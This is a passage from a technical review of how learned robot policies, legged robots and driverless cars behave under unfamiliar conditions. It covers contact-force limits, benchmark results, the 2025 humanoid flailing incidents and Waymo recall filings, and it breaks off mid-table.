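If the arm's moving parts weighed 24 kg, the force would rise by only 10%, because the head moves away and its own mass limits the force. If the head were against a wall and could not move, μ would equal the robot's full 7 kg, and the force at 1 m/s would be about 725 N.

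In the first case, the force peaks about 9 milliseconds after contact. If a policy sends a command every 20 milliseconds, the peak can pass before the next one. The policy then can't react to the collision in time, and only the hand's speed on arrival matters. A demonstrator usually slows down just before touching something. If the object is nearer than the policy's output implies, because the table is higher than in training or the camera image has frozen, the hand arrives before it has slowed down.

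A collision with a hard surface produces more force than one with tissue, because the force grows with the square root of the stiffness k. For a metal tool striking a metal plate, k might be around 10 million N/m. If the plate is fixed, the formula gives about 8,400 N at 1 m/s for the same arm. Motor torque limits don't prevent this, since the force comes from stopping the moving mass.

### Force limits for people

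DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, contains the limits that ISO/TS 15066 adopted, along with the spring constants for measuring contact forces. This is a selection:

| Body region | Limit for clamping (N) | Limit for a brief impact (N) | Spring constant (N/mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | no higher limit | 150 |
| Face | 65 | no higher limit | 75 |
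| Chest | 140 | 280 | 25 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 | 10 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 280 | 75 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 440 | 50 |

The higher limits for impacts apply only to the first half-second of contact. A hand trapped between a robot and a table is therefore subject to one limit for the first blow and a lower one for the press that follows. The clamping limit is 140 N. A soft arm with a stiffness of 550 N/m reaches it when the target position is 25 cm beyond the hand, while an arm with a stiffness of 20,000 N/m reaches it at 7 mm.

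Pressure has a separate limit, which is 190 to 200 N/cm² for the back of the hand. The soft arm's 110 N is below the force limit, but through a tool edge with an area of 0.5 cm² it produces a pressure of 220 N/cm². DGUV counts a robot as failing if it exceeds either limit.

The pressure limits are the levels at which pressure began to hurt in a study of 100 people. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to keep injuries below the lowest grade of a standard medical scale. A robot can therefore exceed a limit without causing serious injury. A force of 150 N on the hand, for example, breaks the rule but may only hurt. For the head, however, designers must arrange the workplace to prevent any contact. If they cannot fully ensure this, they must minimize such contact and measure the force.

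In 2025, ISO moved this material into its main standard for industrial robot installations, ISO 10218-2. According to Zanella and colleagues, the methods for clamping and impact went into Annex M of the new edition unchanged. ISO (2025) labels that annex "informative", meaning that it offers guidance and does not set requirements. The standard excludes consumer products, service robots that the public can access, and any place that people other than working adults can enter. It therefore does not cover a humanoid in a family kitchen or a delivery robot on a pavement, where the limits can serve only as a reference. Even that use is doubtful for children, because the pain study tested adults.

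### Peak forces in a simulated contact task

In *PAC-ACT*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how hard learned policies press when an object's position varies. A simulated arm had to move a thin probe along the inner edge of a rubber and metal ring and touch four regions of it. In each episode, the simulator shifted the ring by up to 2 cm, and the team set 60 N as the highest safe force. They compared ACT (Zhao and colleagues' action-chunk policy) with a diffusion policy and the VLA π0.5. All three had learned from 800 demonstrations, and none received force readings as input.

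The fourth policy, PAC-ACT, began as a copy of ACT. Pang and colleagues then trained it further by reinforcement learning, with a reward that included a penalty for excessive force.

| Policy | Highest peak (N) | Median peak (N) | Force readings above 60 N | Episodes with a reading above 60 N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 8,452.5 | 105.4 | 4.6% | 20% |
| Diffusion policy | 3,144.6 | 6.8 | 2.0% | 56% |
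| π0.5 | 7,349.0 | 8.4 | 5.1% | 88% |
| PAC-ACT | 120.9 | 20.7 | 0.1% | 6% |

Pang and colleagues trace the highest peak to an episode in which ACT, in a state unlike its training data, drove the probe into the rigid table. This fits the mechanism described above, since ACT output absolute positions in this task, which can lie inside a table, and carried out ten steps, or one second of motion, before replanning.

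The last column conflicts with the median peaks. If half of ACT's episodes peaked at 105.4 N or more, at least half must have exceeded 60 N, but the reported share is 20%. For π0.5, the reported share of 88% is too high, because a median peak of 8.4 N means that at least half of its episodes never exceeded 8.4 N. The diffusion policy's figures conflict in the same way. Either the medians describe something other than each episode's peak, or one of the two rows in the original table is wrong. Until someone explains the conflict, neither set of figures can support a ranking of the three policies.

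The highest peaks don't have this problem, but their exact size is unreliable. The probe had a radius of 1.5 mm. If 8,452 N acted evenly over its cross-section, the stress would be about 1,200 N/mm², several times what ordinary structural steel withstands, so a real steel probe would have bent or broken first. The physics engine also introduces error. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same engine, cautions that MuJoCo computes contact once per time step. It therefore smooths out very brief peaks, and the recorded magnitudes are partly artefacts. The readings are reasonable evidence that the policies sometimes drove the probe hard into the table, but not that a real arm would have done so with eight kilonewtons.

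After further training, the highest force peak fell by a factor of 70 but was still twice the safe limit. The share of readings above 60 N fell from 4.6% to 0.1%, and the success rate rose from 60% to 100%. The force penalty probably contributed, but Pang and colleagues changed several things at once. The reward also favoured smooth, quick movements, and a robot that no longer strays off course has fewer chances to hit the table.

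It is also unclear how much of the force came from the shifted object. Every policy faced the same random shifts, so we can't compare the results with those for an object that stayed in one place. The demonstrations may have included similar shifts, in which case the policy's own compounding errors caused the unfamiliar state.

### Forceful contact without any shift

*SafeVLA-Bench* gives a rough measure of how often learned policies make hard contact in ordinary conditions. Fan and colleagues ran 18 policies on the unmodified tasks in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated table-top tasks. They recorded whether each episode succeeded and whether it broke any safety rule, such as a 200 N ceiling on contact force. That ceiling comes from ISO/TS 15066 and is only a rough stand-in, because the scenes contain no people.

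Fifteen of the policies succeeded in more than 90% of episodes but still broke at least one rule in 18–28% of episodes. Some of the rules cover milder faults, such as moving a neighbouring object by more than 5 mm. Across the 18 policies, force exceeded the 200 N ceiling in 12.2% of episodes. π0.5 completed 96.6% of its tasks but exceeded the ceiling in 12% of episodes. On a second set of simulated tasks in kitchens, nine policies exceeded it in about 40% of episodes.

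Most of the force violations on LIBERO were knocks rather than sustained presses, with the force typically staying above the 200 N ceiling for a single time step of 50 milliseconds. Counting only violations that lasted at least two steps removed 64% of them on LIBERO and 30% in the kitchens. Lowering the ceiling to 100 N reduced the average share of safe LIBERO episodes from 78% to 61%, and raising it to 500 N increased the share to 87%.

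Fan and colleagues offer two plausible explanations that don't depend on unfamiliar conditions. Training rewards a policy for matching demonstrated actions or reaching a goal, and neither objective limits the force the robot uses in the process. Some tasks may also make rough contact more likely. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every policy broke a rule in every successful episode.

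Unfamiliar states may still contribute to unsafe behavior. Policies broke a rule in 58% of failed episodes and 22% of successful ones, and a policy that has drifted away from its training data is more likely to fail. The benchmark doesn't deliberately change the surroundings, but a policy can still drift through its own actions. Unsafe successes also occurred outside simulation. In a small test on a real low-cost arm, the SO-101, the team reviewed video of 26 successful attempts and judged 4 unsafe, using only two of their types of rule.

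A single hard contact in an unfamiliar kitchen is therefore weak evidence of distribution shift. The evidence would be much better if, over many attempts there, the policy made hard contact far more often than it usually does.

### When the robot stalls or pushes too weakly

An unfamiliar input produces a large force only if it puts the target far beyond an obstacle or brings the robot to the obstacle too fast, and often it does neither. If the policy outputs a target close to the joint's current position, the torque is nearly zero. This happens when a policy that outputs relative motions reverts to a small average movement. The force can also stay low when a surface is further away than in training, because a target meant to lie 2 cm inside the surface now lies in free air.

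If the gap between the target and the hand's actual position is too small, the arm can also fail to overcome friction or gravity. A 500-gram weight at the hand pulls down with about 5 N. The hand then sags by 9 mm at a stiffness of 550 N/m and by 5 cm at 100 N/m, unless the policy raises its target to compensate. In the wiping task of Xu and colleagues, policies that copied the operator's commands but did not receive them as input often started to move sideways before they were pressing hard enough. One such policy removed all the ink in only 4 of 20 trials, and at least half of it in 13.

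The same policy can fail by colliding with something or by running out of time. In Pang and colleagues' tests, ACT produced the highest peak force, but its failed episodes typically ended because time ran out. It touched an average of 3.14 of the four regions. A success rate counts collisions and timeouts as the same kind of failure, although only a collision could hurt somebody.

A safety score can rate a stalled robot as safe, because a robot that touches nothing never exceeds a force limit. Fan and colleagues found that in 70 of the 81 combinations of policy and task set, no failed episode counted as safe merely because the robot had touched nothing. In the other 11, the share of such cases was at most 7.2%.

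Stalling is harmless only if the arm is not already pressing on something. If a policy stops updating its target position while that position is inside an obstacle, the motors keep pressing with the same force until someone cuts the power or sends a new command. A stalled arm can therefore keep a hand trapped. DGUV requires that a trapped person always have a way to get free, such as a switch that releases the brakes.

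## Unfamiliar ground, lost footing and altered roads

A robot arm reaching for a surface that isn't there usually stops in the air. But a walking robot depends on the ground pushing back on its feet, so missing or unusually soft ground can make it fall or thrash its limbs.

### Inferring the ground from the joints

In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to control ANYmal, a four-legged robot, using only proprioception, with no camera, laser scanner or touch sensors. Joint readings also contain information about the ground. The leg stops short of its position target if the foot lands early, and moves in a way it wasn't commanded to if the foot slips. One reading is rarely enough to tell such events apart, so the network uses the last two seconds of readings.

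The training had two stages, both in simulation. A "teacher" policy received the exact terrain shape, friction and contact forces from the simulator. It condensed them into a list of numbers l̄ and chose an action ā. A "student" policy then learned to produce the same two outputs from the history of proprioception alone, by minimising

(ā − a)² + (l̄ − l)²

where a and l are the student's own versions. The second term makes the student reconstruct from its joints what the teacher got from the simulator. Lee and colleagues collected the training states with DAgger, using the teacher as the expert.

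On the robot, the network ran 400 times a second, each time adjusting the rhythm of the legs and the target position of each foot. PD controllers then drove the joints towards the resulting angles. When a front foot struck a step 16.8 cm high, the network's internal estimate of the ground ahead rose. On the next swing the foot lifted as high as 22.5 cm, compared with at most 12.9 cm on flat ground, although nobody had programmed this reflex. Memory also helped against pushes. In simulation, a steady sideways force of 50 N moved the robot 35.5% less off course when the network had two seconds of history than when it had a single reading.

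The robot trained only on rigid terrain, yet it walked through mud, snow, moss and thick vegetation without falling. It also climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm while carrying a 10 kg load, which the simulator had never included. So unfamiliar ground alone need not make a learned walker fall, plausibly because soft ground produces joint readings similar to those from rigid ground of varying height and friction, which the training covered.

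An older controller, built on an explicit model of the robot, did worse. On a wet whiteboard, it swung the robot's legs aggressively and the robot fell. This shows that controllers without learned policies can also make violent corrections under conditions they weren't designed for.

Humanoids have less margin for error because they stand on two feet with a high centre of mass. In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026), researchers put a Unitree G1 on a soft mattress, a surface it had not been trained on. The robot kept its balance while crouching with both feet planted, but the researchers judged that walking stably on the mattress would need dedicated training.

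### How corrections grow without a floor

A standing robot can correct a forward lean by pressing its toes down. The ankle motor pushes the foot against the floor, and the floor's reaction turns the whole body back. When the robot is in the air, the same torque mostly turns the foot. The lean still appears in the policy's next input, so the policy commands another correction.

Let e be the tilt of the body, k the size of the policy's correction per degree of tilt, and g the effect of each unit of correction on the body. Then

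e(t+1) = (1 − gk) · e(t)

Suppose k is 0.5. On the ground, with g = 1, the tilt halves at every step. With g = 0, the tilt stays the same and the policy repeats its correction indefinitely. With g = −0.4, the tilt grows by 20% per step. With g = 5, the tilt oscillates violently, changing sign and growing by 50% at every step.

These values are invented, but g can change for physical reasons when a robot hangs from a rope. Its legs no longer support its weight, so the same torque accelerates them much more, and their motion jerks the body the other way. The robot also swings like a pendulum, and leg movements in time with the swing can enlarge it.

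Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *HAFO*, tested humanoid controllers in this situation. They trained a policy while a simulated spring and damper pulled on the robot like a rope. When the simulated robot hung in the air, its commands had a jerkiness score of 0.38, compared with 4.52 for a version without the force training. Its arms were off their intended angles by an average of 0.20 radians, compared with 1.16 radians (66 degrees) for the other version. On a real G1, a comparison controller reacted to the rope's normal swing as if the robot were losing its balance, and the robot oscillated violently.

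The simulated result is good evidence for distribution shift, since a simulated robot has no worn motor or loose cable that could explain it. But it doesn't isolate the rope's effect, because the weaker version had none of the force training.

According to Dong and colleagues, operators normally put the robot's feet on the ground, adjust its posture, start the policy and then release the support rope. Some keep the support attached throughout. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) describes a G1 tethered to a gantry for safety during every deployment. A gantry prevents a fall but doesn't limit the force of the robot's arms.

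### The two Unitree incidents of 2025

Two videos from 2025 show humanoids flailing while attached to a crane or frame. News reports often mention them together, but the evidence about their causes differs.

The first video, which spread in early May, shows a robot beside two workers in what appears to be a Chinese factory. The robot suddenly flails its limbs, knocks over equipment and forces the workers back. *Malfunction*, from heise online, reported that nobody was injured and that the factory was unknown.

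Reports differ on how certain it is that the robot was an H1. Ngo (2025), in *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?*, wrote that it had been confirmed as the H1, a 1.8-metre, 47 kg humanoid. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* said only that people believed it was an H1, and TechSpot described a robot "resembling" one.

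The popular explanation came from outsiders. New Atlas reported a YouTube channel's observation that the robot was tethered by its head, and suggested that the tether could have disturbed its balance and triggered its corrections for a fall. It also said the workers might have run a program that malfunctioned. Unitree, the manufacturer, had not replied to New Atlas's questions.

Boing Boing (2025) reports that a worker pulled the crane back and the robot stopped moving once it hung in the air, which fits the balance explanation poorly. If missing foot contact caused the flailing, lifting the robot should not have stopped it. TechSpot also says the robot walked forward while it flailed, so its feet were probably touching the floor part of the time. A tether that carries some of the robot's weight could still be an unfamiliar condition. The robot may also have stopped for another reason, since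 heise online says that the engineers switched it off. Distribution shift is a reasonable guess for the May incident, but nobody has confirmed it.

The July video comes from REK, which develops remotely piloted fighting robots. Its robot thrashed while hanging from a crane until the crane came down, narrowly missing the technicians. *How a humanoid robot had a meltdown during lab testing session* (Dynamic Business) and *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* (Ngo, 2025) both identify the robot as an H1.

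The operators' explanation, written by Cix Liv of REK, was that "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". This matches the mechanism above and the behaviour Dong and colleagues observed. By this account, the incident was also an operating error, because people started the policy in a condition it wasn't prepared for.

Ngo notes that nobody had independently verified the clip and that some viewers suspected a publicity stunt. Liv had asked people to make the video go viral to help pay for repairs. There are no published logs, and there is no public evidence that the same policy worked on the ground or that the hardware was sound. The July incident is the better example of distribution shift, but it relies on one party's account.

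### When the terrain map is wrong

A controller that senses terrain only by touch can't detect a hazard before reaching it. Lee and colleagues wrote that their robot will walk off a cliff if someone commands it to. The robot also had to walk slowly because it detected each obstacle by making contact with it.

In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) added depth sensing. Software combined depth readings from cameras or a laser scanner (lidar) into a height map of the surroundings, which it updated 20 times a second. The policy ran 50 times a second and read 208 heights from the map, 52 around each foot.

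Such a map can be wrong in several ways:

- Snow reflects light and has little texture, so stereo cameras may return no depth at all. If they do detect the surface, the robot's legs sink below it.
- Tall grass looks as solid as rock, and an overhanging branch becomes a tall obstacle.
- A reflective metal floor can appear as a trench.
- When a foot slips, the software misjudges how far the robot has moved and adds new readings in the wrong place.

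Miki and colleagues therefore trained a gate that controls how much of the map reaches the policy. A network with memory first combines the map and the proprioception into an intermediate estimate b′. The final estimate is

b = g(b′) + m ⊙ α

where g is another small network, m is a list of features computed from the map, and α is a list of weights between 0 and 1 that the gate computes from b′. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item. When the weights are near 0, the map features hardly count and the robot walks by feel.

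The gate learned its weights from deliberately corrupted maps. The map had ordinary noise in 60% of the training episodes, large offsets like those from deep snow or drift in 30%, and so much noise in 10% that it was useless. The student policy still had to match a teacher with perfect terrain information, so it did best by relying on the map only to the extent that it matched what the robot sensed through its legs.

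In one test the team placed a foam block in the robot's path. The map showed a solid step, and the robot prepared to stand on it. As its foot sank, the robot lowered its estimate of the block's height, and it kept the lower estimate after the foot had left the foam. When the team covered the sensors, the robot bumped into the first stair, raised its height estimate and climbed the stairs. On the way down it landed hard on its front feet but kept its balance.

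With working sensors, it reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm, whereas the blind controller began to fail at 20 cm. It also walked at 1.2 metres per second on flat ground, twice as fast as the blind controller. It completed a 2.2 km mountain hike in 78 minutes without falling, about the time a hiking guide suggests for people.

When a robot's map misses a bump or a soft patch, the robot can recover by feel because it can touch the surface. At an edge, it detects the drop too late. Miki and colleagues acknowledge that where the map has a hidden area, as at a cliff or between stepping stones, their policy treats the ground as continuous and the robot may step off. They propose giving the policy an explicit measure of uncertainty.

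Later work took up that proposal. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025) introduced a network that selects the map points relevant to the robot's current movement, and these points indicated the robot's upcoming footholds. Zhang, Klemm and colleagues (2026), in *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding*, extended that design with a learned map that gives every point a position and an uncertainty value. The map marks hidden areas as highly uncertain instead of flat. The same mapping software runs during training and on the robot, so the policy is trained on the map errors it will meet. The method worked on a four-legged and a two-legged robot, including on terrain absent from training.

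Maps remain vulnerable to position drift. *Learning Locomotion on Discrete Terrain via Minimal Proximity Sensing* (2026) raised the error in estimated speed to four times the level common in training. In simulation, a controller that relied on an accumulated height map lost much more of its success rate than one that used distance sensors on the robot's feet. *Proprioceptive Simultaneous Base and Terrain Elevation Estimation for Legged Robot Locomotion* (2026) proposes a remedy that needs no camera. The robot measures the height of the ground relative to its body at every footstep, so software can build a map from these measurements and use it to limit the drift.

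Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, replaced the gradual gate with a switch. Their robot, a four-legged Unitree Go2, has one depth camera. A network predicts terrain features from the images, along with a variance for each feature. Its training loss, up to a constant factor, adds up

(error)² / variance + log(variance)

over the features. A large variance shrinks the first term but raises the second, so it pays only when the prediction is likely to be wrong. A second network turns these variances and other signals into a score between 0 and 1. Below 0.5 the software removes the visual features completely, and it restores them only when the score reaches 0.8, which prevents rapid flickering.

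The switch is all-or-nothing because, during training, the policy received the terrain features either in full or as zeros. Features multiplied by 0.4 would be an unfamiliar input, creating a distribution shift inside the system.

Wang and colleagues tested three versions in simulation with badly corrupted depth images. The table gives the percentage of 100 episodes in which the robot crossed the terrain.

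| Version | Rough flat | Uphill | Downhill | Upstairs | Downstairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100 | 99 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| No variance estimate or switch | 96 | 79 | 84 | 73 | 91 |
| Teacher never practised without the map | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Practice at walking blind made the largest difference. Without it, the student had no sound behaviour to copy when the images failed. The switch removed most of the remaining failures. The test favoured the system because the corruptions were stronger forms of those used in training, although the switch also rejected two kinds of corruption that were absent from training.

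The team covered the real robot's camera, shone a flashlight into it and waved a mirror in front of it, running five trials of each condition. The robot walked normally in nearly all conditions. On stairs with strong artificial motion blur, it succeeded in three of five trials at 0.5 metres per second and two of five at 1.0. These tests did not include gaps or high platforms. A robot that has lost sight of a gap cannot feel how wide it is, so the fallback does not enable it to jump the gap blind.

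### Searching for the push that topples a walker

A record without falls shows only that a controller can handle the conditions it has encountered. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a second policy to make the robot fall, in order to find conditions the controller can't handle. This adversary observes the robot and chooses small disturbances 50 times a second. It loses reward for every time step in which the robot stays up and gains reward for tilting and shaking the robot's body.

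The team attacked Miki and colleagues' controller with an adversary that could falsify the measured tilt by up to 3 degrees and change the commanded speed by up to half a metre per second. On flat ground, this was enough to topple the robot in simulation. The same attack destabilised the real robot, but an early stop prevented damage. When the tilt error was limited to 2 degrees, the attack failed both in simulation and on the real robot.

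An error of 3 degrees is realistic, because the team measured peaks of almost that size in the errors in the robot's tilt estimate as it walked across a flat indoor floor. However, the adversary needed to combine at least two of three disturbances to succeed: false tilt, awkward commands and forces of up to 15 N on the feet.

Ordinary tests can miss such weaknesses. Shi and colleagues tested a simpler blind controller with random pushes of up to 100 N in four standard patterns, and none caused a fall in 1,000 trials. The learned adversary, with the same force limit, made the robot fall every time. The team also gave 100 volunteers with a robotics background five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with joysticks, and three succeeded. Their successful attacks took 4 to 11.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds for an adversary restricted to similar information.

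This casts some doubt on tests that use only a few strong pushes. *ADP* (2026), for example, compares humanoid controllers by suddenly changing the robot's speed by 3 metres per second in one of four directions. A robot could pass this test and still fall under a well-timed series of small disturbances.

Deliberate attacks like these provide little evidence of how often robots fall in ordinary use. The disturbances were each ordinary in size, but training had rarely or never included them in that sequence.

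Shi and colleagues then retrained the controller, replacing the random disturbances with the adversary's in 5% of cases. A newly trained adversary could not topple the robot even with tilt errors of 5 degrees, and the robot's accuracy in following commands barely changed. The retrained robot also did better on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original quickly lost its balance when disturbed. *Keep on Going* (2025) applies the idea to humanoids by alternating between training the adversary and training the motion policy, so each new attack targets the improved robot.

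### Flooded lanes and freeway construction

A driverless car can usually slow down or stop without losing its balance. Two recalls in 2026 by the driverless taxi company Waymo show that a car can choose the wrong response to an altered road as well as fail to perceive the change. The details come from Waymo's filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator.

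NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an unoccupied Waymo car that came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit on 20 April 2026. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The recall covered 3,791 driving systems, and the filing describes the defect as slowing but not stopping after such a detection on higher-speed roads.

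The car had the relevant information, but a later part of the system chose the wrong action, so detection alone does not explain the failure. That part may have been a learned planner trained on too few examples of floods, or a hand-written rule with a badly chosen threshold. The field for the cause is blank in the filing, so it is unclear whether distribution shift was responsible.

On the day of the event, Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain as an interim remedy, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from places and times with a raised risk of flooded, higher-speed roads. This makes cars less likely to encounter a flooded road but doesn't change how they respond if they do. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May.

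NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 systems and describes failures in freeway construction zones. In six events in Phoenix in April, Waymo cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how the cars responded to closures. But on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes where construction was under way.

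The filing attributes the Bay Area events to the system failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A failure to recognise the zone is consistent with distribution shift, because cones and temporary signs change a familiar road, but Waymo has not published how much construction its training data contained. If a car recognised the zone and entered it to avoid another hazard, the error was in how it weighed the two dangers.

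Waymo addressed both causes with new software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more appropriate priority and slows the car when it may be inside one. It also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that enters a zone. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June every affected vehicle capable of driverless operation had the new software.

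## Misleading, missing and changed sensor input

Waymo's cars encountered roads that had physically changed. A robot's sensor input can also change while its surroundings stay the same, such as when someone bumps a camera, a faulty connection keeps delivering an old image, or rain scatters a laser beam, much as snow corrupts a walking robot's terrain map. Most of the measurements come from simulated robot arms, because a simulator can change one input without changing anything else.

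### Seven kinds of change

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, altered the table-top tasks of LIBERO to produce 10,030 variants. They changed seven things:

- the layout of the objects, by adding distracting objects or moving the target
- the viewpoint of the fixed camera, by moving it up to twice as far away, turning it by 2 to 10 degrees, or shifting it around the scene
- the arm's starting pose, by displacing its joints by 0.1 to 0.5 radians (0.5 radians is about 29 degrees)
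- the wording of the instruction
- the colour and direction of the light, the highlights and the shadows
- the textures of the table and the background
- the quality of the image, for example by blurring it

In 2025 tests, OpenVLA completed 76.5% of the original tasks but only 15.6% of the variants. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version that adds a wrist camera, fell from 97.1% to 69.6%. Scores reported in 2026 are higher. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) measured 80.0% on the full set for a VLA called ABot-M0, without training it on any altered tasks. The highest score on the full set among these works is 88.8%, from *E0.5* (X-Era AI Lab, 2026), a model that predicts the future 3D shape of the scene along with the robot's actions. The same work lists 84.4% for π0.5.

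| Success by kind of change (%) | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | ABot-M0 | π0.5 | E0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 0.8 | 56.4 | 65.7 | 78.4 | 84.4 |
| Starting pose | 3.5 | 31.9 | 60.8 | 73.6 | 83.7 |
| Object layout | 28.5 | 74.2 | 79.1 | 84.5 | 85.6 |
| Instruction | 23.0 | 79.5 | 83.9 | 80.8 | 88.0 |
| Image noise | 15.2 | 75.8 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| Background | 34.8 | 93.3 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 95.5 |
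| Lighting | 8.1 | 88.7 | 94.9 | 96.2 | 98.5 |
| All variants | 15.6 | 69.6 | 80.0 | 84.4 | 88.8 |

Some higher figures come from smaller samples. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot*, report a 95.8% success rate for a system in which a language model plans the task, consults a video of a demonstration and calls π0.5 for the delicate steps. They tested it on 120 variants, with 17 or 18 for each kind of change. With so few tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 91% to 98%. Most of the variants came from the two hardest of five difficulty levels, but Bao and colleagues say their figures can't be compared with those on the public leaderboard.

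### Why position matters more than lighting

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, ran six released models through the full set three times each. Average success was 58.3% with a changed camera viewpoint, 60.4% with a changed starting pose and 95.4% with changed lighting. All six models scored lowest on either the camera or the pose change. Scores on the unaltered tasks did not reveal this weakness, because the best and worst models differed by only 1.6 percentage points.

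Moving the camera, unlike changing the colour of the lamp, changes where the bowl appears in the image, so the motion that suited that part of the image in training now leads to the wrong place. If a camera one metre from the table turns by 5 degrees, the point at the centre of its image shifts by about 9 cm, which is more than the 7.9 cm opening of the simulated gripper. A policy could cancel much of this error by comparing the gripper with the bowl in the same image, but many policies seem to learn positions instead. In tests by Fei and colleagues, five of the ten models lost little performance when extra objects appeared on the table, while moving the target caused a significant drop.

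A new starting pose has a different effect. If the demonstrations all start from nearly the same pose, a new one immediately puts the arm in a state it would otherwise reach only after its errors had compounded. Wang and colleagues describe this category as robot "appearance or embodiment", but the LIBERO-Plus specification changes only the joint angles, so the 60.4% is not evidence about transferring a policy to a different robot.

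The models' resistance to lighting changes depends partly on the wrist camera, whose close view of the object changes less. The success rates of OpenVLA and two other models without a wrist camera fell by 50 to 72 percentage points when the lighting changed. Fei and colleagues also replaced the fixed camera's image with a black one. Three models that still had a wrist camera image succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts, but their success rates fell to nearly zero when both images were black.

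The ranking of the seven changes is not a general rule, because there is no common scale for comparing a 15-degree camera shift with a red lamp. Training can also change the order. When Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied episodes, its camera score rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but its score for starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The gap also narrows across models from different years, and E0.5 does hardly worse with a new starting pose than with a new object layout.

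Different teams can report very different scores for a model of the same name. FastWAM, which learns from predicted video, scored 44.7% on changed viewpoints when Wang and colleagues tested it but 16.0% in the comparison published with *E0.5*. The two groups may have used different trained versions. A difference of a few points between scores from different teams is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

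Outside a benchmark, several things can change at once. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes, with 2,000 trials for each pair, and found that it consistently succeeded less often than the separate effects would predict. If a robot's camera is bumped and the room's lighting also changes, the robot may therefore fail more often than tests of each change alone would indicate.

### Changes in the robot's own hardware

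*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the LIBERO tasks fixed and changed only the hardware. It tested nine models with eleven kinds of change, each at five severities, in 881,500 simulated episodes. Average success fell from 93.2% on the normal hardware to 76.7% at the middle severity and 50.9% at the highest.

At the middle severity, moving the fixed camera reduced success the most. Shifting it 20 degrees around the table and changing its distance by 20% cut the success rate to 44.8%. This supports the finding that camera position matters greatly, but LIBERO-RIG includes no changes in lighting or starting pose for comparison.

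Some faults aren't visible in the image, such as an error in the software's calibration between camera and arm, which makes every commanded movement go off at an angle. With this fault, X-VLA, which outputs absolute hand poses, averaged 96.8% success, compared with 97.6% with correct calibration. The other models averaged between 46% and 78% with the fault. This is consistent with the advantage that absolute position targets have over relative motions within an action chunk, but X-VLA also differs from the others in its training data and chunk length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Moving the camera reduced X-VLA's success to 29.5%, even though it uses absolute targets.

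A change in timing can be just as destructive. The models learned to send 20 commands a second, each for a movement of up to 5 cm. The arm completes only about 17% of a commanded movement before the next command arrives, so the models learned to command much larger movements than they needed. At five commands a second, the arm has time to complete about 64%. A 5 cm command then moves the hand about 3.2 cm instead of 0.85 cm, and the hand overshoots, which reduced the success rate to 15.3%.

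False proprioception had almost no effect when it reached only the policy. When Cui and colleagues added random errors to the reported hand position, success stayed at 93.1%. This is unsurprising for VLAs that take no proprioception as input, but OpenVLA-OFT also kept its normal success rate when the reported pose was completely corrupted. But when the same kind of noise, with a typical error of 2 cm, entered the low-level controller's own estimate of the arm's state, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 96% to 47%. A real fault in a joint sensor would probably affect both the policy and the controller.

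Training on varied images did not protect against these invisible faults. A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on LIBERO-Plus did much better than the ordinary version when the camera moved (78.7% against 59.0%), but slightly worse when the calibration was wrong (66.3% against 67.3%).

### A black image and a frozen image

In *Blackout vs. Freeze* (September 2026), Suh, Han and colleagues measured how a broken camera affects a robot's movements and contacts as well as its success rate. They used two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, on LIBERO, and trained each once with proprioception and once without, which gave four policies. Every policy received images from a fixed scene camera and a wrist camera.

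The team then simulated a fault in one camera at a time. In a blackout, the policy received an entirely black image. In a freeze, it kept receiving the image from the moment the fault began, while the simulated robot continued to move. The fault began either at the start of the episode or shortly after the gripper closed, and lasted until the episode ended. For each combination, the physical measurements cover 150 episodes, with 15 starting arrangements for each of ten tasks.

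The measures included:

- sustained force, meaning a contact force above 100 N in at least five consecutive recordings, or about a quarter of a second
- contact with anything other than the target and the table
- movement of another object by more than 2 cm
- a joint that exceeded the manufacturer's speed limit
- a joint that came close to the end of its range
- a dropped target object

The table shows the results for faults present from the start, for the policies with proprioception.

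| Model and fault | Success (%) | Episodes with sustained force (%) | Episodes with a joint over its speed limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
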